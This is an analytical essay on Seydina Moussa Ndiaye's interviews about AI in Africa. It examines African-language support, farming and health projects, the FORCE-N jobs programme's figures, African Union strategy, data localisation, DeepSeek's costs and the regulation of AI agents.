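In the 2024 UN News interview, Ndiaye said he hoped AI would make African cultures better known. TechPlugged's *Senegal's Seydina Moussa Ndiaye Advocates for Africa-First AI Approach* paraphrases this as AI becoming "a megaphone" for them. WATHI recommends digital lessons and platforms in local languages, and teaching tools that reflect the region's cultures, so that pupils learn more easily and feel that they belong, but none of Ndiaye's ten quotations mentions language.

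The two ideas go together well, but both need AI that handles African languages well, and so far it handles them badly. Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*, cite results from SAHARA, a benchmark that tests AI models on 517 African languages. English consistently ranks near the top, while models are systematically worse at reasoning, text generation and classification in Wolof, Pulaar, Hausa and other widely spoken African languages. SAHARA dates from 2025, so the newest models may have narrowed the gap.

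Even Wolof is difficult for AI, although more than 80% of Senegal's people speak it and it has more AI training data than any other Senegalese language. City dwellers mix it with French, which software handles poorly, and many people who never learned to read French write Wolof in Ajami, a script based on Arabic. The Ajami collection that covers the most Senegalese languages has fewer than 70 rows of text for any of them. Serer has more than a million speakers but very little digital text, and Joola is used mostly in conversation and on local radio.

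Carrying out WATHI's recommendation would take more than better models. Senegal has recognised six national languages since 1971 and has official spellings for them. But Mbaye and colleagues find that schools still use them very little, partly because they lack suitable teaching materials. AI could help produce those materials if people who know the languages check the results. The government's plan for AI tutors in local languages, which Socialnetlink describes, will face the same shortage of text.

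On misinformation, neither these talks nor a search of French-language coverage has turned up any statement in Ndiaye's own words.

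## Longer interviews on jobs, farming, health and how Africa should build AI

Ndiaye gave his most practical answers in three longer interviews, with Expertise France in 2024, Socialnetlink in 2025 and Rutkowska in 2025 or later. He talked about a rice project, a health start-up, the jobs programme he directs, and what governments should do so that Africa can have its own AI.

### Farming and health

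Ndiaye told Expertise France about a project in Senegal that maps rice crops and estimates their yields. He didn't explain the method, but projects like this often use satellite radar, which works through cloud. A flooded paddy reflects little of the radar signal at first and more as the rice grows, so software can identify rice fields by how their reflection changes over a season. It then estimates the harvest by comparing the fields' growth with that of plots where people have weighed the crop. Senegal buys much of its rice abroad, so an early estimate helps the government plan imports.

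He told Rutkowska that adopting AI in farming is "relatively straightforward" because the technology is mature, and that even the methods from his doctorate, more than twenty years ago, are still useful. He sees a lack of political will and of coordination between governments, agriculture ministries and farmers.

That seems too optimistic for tools that have to work on farms. Sharada Mohanty, David Hughes and Marcel Salathé trained a model to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves (*Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, 2016). It was right more than 99% of the time on photographs like those it had learned from, but only about 31% on photographs taken in other conditions. Newer models are much better, but they still need testing on local crops. Even with a correct diagnosis, farmers still have to pay for treatment. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank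 Schilbach combined trials of farming advice sent by phone and found that it raised yields by about 4% (*Realizing the potential of digital development*, 2019). That is good value given how little a text message costs, but it isn't enough to end hunger.

His health example is KERA, a Senegalese start-up whose software collects information from patients before they see a doctor. This shortens the consultation and helps with a first diagnosis. Senegal has roughly one doctor for every 10,000 people, so saving a few minutes on each patient could matter a lot.

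The company now does much more, according to allAfrica's *Moustapha Cissé dans le classement TIME des 100 personnalités les plus influentes* (2026). Its platform brings together medical records, laboratory results, prescriptions and insurance data. In June 2025 the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, approved investing up to about $10 million to help it expand in West Africa and develop health insurance. None of this shows whether patients are healthier. Co-founder Moustapha Cissé ran Google's AI centre in Ghana and, like Ndiaye, has sat on Senegal's National Digital Council, so Ndiaye may know the company better than most.

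Ndiaye is more cautious about health than about farming. He told Rutkowska that health data are hard to get anywhere in the world, and that African countries are only beginning to write the laws for managing them.

He also complained to Expertise France that most AI projects linked to the UN's development goals are in farming, health and education, "because they are the most lucrative". "Lucrative" is an odd word, since smallholders and public clinics have little to spend, but he may have been thinking of grants and development finance. He wanted more research in other sectors but didn't name any, and he later told Rutkowska that health and farming were the most promising. Both views can be right, because a promising sector can still attract more than its share of the money, but he gives a ministry little help in deciding what to fund instead.

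### FORCE-N and its 70,000 jobs

Ndiaye explained to Socialnetlink how FORCE-N works. The programme is free for participants and first helps each young person choose a career, using personality and computing tests and webinars with professionals. Participants then study for a certificate in that field and do practical projects with a mentor, while a placement team helps with CVs and interviews. To encourage companies to hire women, FORCE-N offers to pay half of the women's wages for six months. Participants who would rather start a business can get workshop space and seed money.

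FORCE-N's target is at least 70,000 digital jobs in six years from November 2021, at least 70% of them for women. Ndiaye said that by the end of 2024 the programme had found work for 23,599 young people or improved the work they had. That is about 7,500 a year, and the programme would need to roughly double that to about 15,500 to reach 70,000 in the remaining three years. Ndiaye expected to speed up because everything was now in place. But FORCE-N's website gives its period as 2022 to 2026, which would leave two years and require more than 23,000 a year.

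The 23,599 figure includes people whose existing jobs improved, and Ndiaye didn't say how many of the jobs were new. TechAfrica News' *1,200 Delivery Drivers Trained in Dakar as Force-N Sénégal Advances Digital Skills* (2025) describes the programme's training for people who presumably already had work. If FORCE-N counts each of those drivers as an improved job, its total can rise by 1,200 without anyone new finding work.

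Other counts are much lower. Mastercard Foundation's *FORCE-N* lists 3,961 jobs "created or improved", a figure from May 2024 or earlier. Njoya (2025), in *Senegal's Force-N Program Launches Steering Committee to Boost Digital Jobs*, called the results "modest" and reported that the programme had connected 13,554 young people to job opportunities. That is about 10,000 below the figure Ndiaye gave for seven months earlier, even though one would expect more people to hear about jobs than to get them. The two figures may measure different things, or Njoya's may be out of date.

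The most recent claim is far more positive. Sow reported in *Connect Emploi* on 28 October 2026 that FORCE-N had far exceeded its target of helping 70,000 young people into work. Sow cited Ousmane Gaye, who runs the programme's placement and entrepreneurship work and gave no detailed figures. If both Gaye and Ndiaye are right, FORCE-N helped more than 46,000 people in 22 months, or about 2,100 a month, up from roughly 620 a month before. That isn't impossible, but the claim needs support from a published count that separates new jobs from improved ones and shows how many went to women.

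Even a count of new jobs would include people who would have found work anyway. In a 2017 review of trials in developing countries, the World Bank economist David McKenzie found that for every 100 people offered vocational training, fewer than three got a job they would not otherwise have had. FORCE-N offers more than training, so it may do better. But the Mastercard Foundation has committed $35 million, or $500 for each of the 70,000 jobs. At that price, the programme is unlikely to be the reason most of them exist.

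Ndiaye doesn't discuss jobs lost to AI in any of the three interviews. The only harm to workers he raises is exploitation of data annotators. This is a serious gap, because FORCE-N prepares beginners for digital work, and AI is already good at simple programming and online customer service. The African Union lists job losses among AI's risks in its strategy and wants retraining for people whose jobs are in danger.

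### What he wants governments to do

Ndiaye's advice to Rutkowska amounts to a five-step programme, though he didn't present it as a list:

1. Each country sets up a body with a clear mandate to carry out its AI strategy, find the money and coordinate ministries.
2. African countries build shared infrastructure and networks, because none can stand up to the big technology companies alone.
3. A continental law keeps data collected in Africa on the continent and lets countries share them.
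4. Developers adapt open models with African data, which also reduces bias.
5. In the long term, researchers look for kinds of AI that need less computing power and data.

Ndiaye puts the national body first because he thinks Africa already has plenty of plans. He told Socialnetlink that more than twenty African countries had written AI strategies, often without saying how they would carry them out. He said that in several countries, AI communities and sometimes companies were ahead of the state.

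### How far the African Union has got

African Union ministers adopted the Continental AI Strategy in Accra in July 2024. In its acknowledgements, the African Union names more than forty people but not Ndiaye, though it also thanks unnamed experts from member states.

Within its five areas, the strategy recommends that governments and businesses adopt AI, starting with sectors such as farming, health and education. It also calls for ethical principles, technical safety standards, support for AI start-ups and a larger African role in global rule-making.

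The Union wants most investment to come from within Africa, so that the continent controls what it builds. It calls private African funding "insignificant" so far. Ndiaye's examples show the problem, since FORCE-N relies on the Mastercard Foundation and KERA has turned to the International Finance Corporation.

The strategy's timetable is slow. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is mostly preparation, covering national strategies, fundraising, training and an advisory committee. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects don't start until 2028.

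The clearest step so far came in April 2025, when 52 African countries adopted a declaration on AI in Kigali, according to Socialnetlink. They agreed to create an African AI council to coordinate national policies and a fund to pay for projects. Socialnetlink gives the fund's size as $60 million in one article and $60 billion in another. The declaration gives $60 billion as a goal for public, private and charitable money, not as money already paid in. It is better to treat the fund as a promise until there is a public account of what it has raised and spent.

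### Keeping African data in Africa

Ndiaye told Rutkowska that Africa needs a continental legal framework to ensure that data collected there "remains in Africa". He added that Africans must use the data to build their own products, not just store it.

The main economic argument against such a law is that it makes computing more expensive. A company that must store its data locally has fewer suppliers to choose from, and those suppliers may charge more if they are small or have to run generators. Small firms would probably suffer most, because they rent payroll, payment and accounting software from foreign companies that may see no reason to open an African site. A strict law would also stop a start-up in Dakar from sending its customers' questions to an AI model in Europe or America. If other regions copied the rule, African call centres could lose access to the foreign customer data they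 work with.

*The Costs of Data Localisation*, by Matthias Bauer, Hosuk Lee-Makiyama and colleagues (2014), estimated how much GDP six countries and the European Union would lose because of data storage rules and related laws, from 0.1% in India to 1.7% in Vietnam. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the paper was written for a think tank that favours free trade and none of the countries was African.

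A rule requiring data to stay in Africa should cost less than a set of national rules, since a Senegalese company could still use a data centre in Nairobi or Johannesburg. But Dakar is much closer to Lisbon than to either city, so the rule might exclude the most convenient server.

The African Union's proposal is milder than Ndiaye's. In its strategy, the Union calls for a regional instrument to guide cross-border data sharing and transfers, in line with the Malabo Convention, its treaty on cybersecurity and data protection. The Union adopted that treaty in 2014, but it took effect only in 2023, when enough countries had ratified it. A law to keep data in Africa could take as long.

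It would make more sense to start with the most sensitive data, such as health and identity records. Senegal's government already aims to host all sensitive data within the country by 2034, under the technology plan it launched in February 2025.

### What "our own AI" means

When Rutkowska asked how African countries could achieve data sovereignty, Ndiaye replied that the first step was "building our own AI". But he told Socialnetlink that Africa should not try to compete with the technology giants, at least in the short and medium term.

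These answers conflict only if "our own AI" means models Africans have built from scratch. Ndiaye told Rutkowska that building generative AI that way is extremely expensive, and that customising open models is more practical. For example, a developer can train an open model further on Wolof conversations or Senegalese medical notes. This takes far less computing power than the original training, especially if the developer adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The finished product can run in Senegal and serve purposes Senegalese people have chosen, but its developer still depends on a foreign company to make the next open model.

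His advice to the private sector is harder to reconcile with staying out of the race. He told Socialnetlink that African companies should be "very bold" and offer solutions to the world, while staying rooted in their local markets. But a Dakar company that sells abroad will be competing with the giants, and its rivals can download the same open models. Its advantage is its knowledge of Senegalese languages and customers, which matters little to a buyer in Brazil.

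### What DeepSeek proves

In early 2025, open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rivalled leading American ones. Ndiaye told Socialnetlink this showed that Africa didn't necessarily need investment on the scale of America's $500 billion, or even France's €109 billion, to develop AI that could solve its own problems.

That is true, but the American figure was for Stargate, a four-year plan to build data centres, and the French one was a total of investment pledges, many of them also for data centres. Such sites train many models and then run them for millions of users, so neither sum was the price of a model.

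The better-known figure of $5.6 million comes from the magazine's editorial, and Ndiaye didn't repeat it. DeepSeek calculated it in its V3 technical report by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this covered only the model's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion, so an African university could not have done the same with $5.6 million.

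It can still use the result, and this part of Ndiaye's argument has grown stronger. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest closed ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covered a congressional report which found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. If firms with that much money build on somebody else's model, a Senegalese start-up can reasonably do the same. Doing so carries a political risk, because the two committee chairs behind the report want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work.

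Open models also cost money to run. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and needs a server with about eight high-end chips, which are scarce in most of Africa. This is a good reason for Ndiaye's last step, research into AI that needs less computing power. An early example is InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024. It has only 0.4 billion parameters, covers five African languages and did about as well as some much larger models on several tests. It may be enough for a narrow task such as sorting messages, but it can't replace a leading model.

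Ndiaye told Socialnetlink that universities would have to change to do this sort of research. Academics tend to treat research as a personal matter and work only with their own students. He wants large teams from several disciplines that can take a problem from theory to a working product, and much closer ties with companies.

### Regulation and AI agents

Ndiaye told Socialnetlink that African institutions should not regulate AI too much before they understand it, or imitate others by adopting restrictive rules that hold back local innovation. He wants lawmakers to learn how AI works, and how their own country's AI companies and researchers work, before they write rules.

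He sees checking products as more urgent, and wants a continental framework "very quickly" to ensure that AI systems developed or deployed in Africa are properly validated under international standards. He had already told Expertise France in 2024 that models need testing before they reach users, and that the state should control the deployment of some tools. By 2025 he had a new reason, the arrival of AI agents, which act more autonomously and interact with their surroundings. An agent with access to a farmer's mobile money account could misunderstand the farmer and buy the wrong fertiliser, while a chatbot would only give bad advice.

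Ndiaye also sees a commercial benefit in validating African AI to international standards, which would let non-Africans use it too. This means accepting some foreign rules, but a technical test for reliability is easier to adopt than a whole law, and a company that hopes to export will probably have to pass the test anyway.

Finding people to do the checking is difficult, because the regulators who would have to validate AI quickly need time to understand it. A continental body could help by pooling the few experts. Approving an agent once would not be enough, because its behaviour can change whenever the company behind the underlying model updates it. Ndiaye included monitoring after deployment when he discussed ethics with Socialnetlink, and for agents this may matter more than the first approval.
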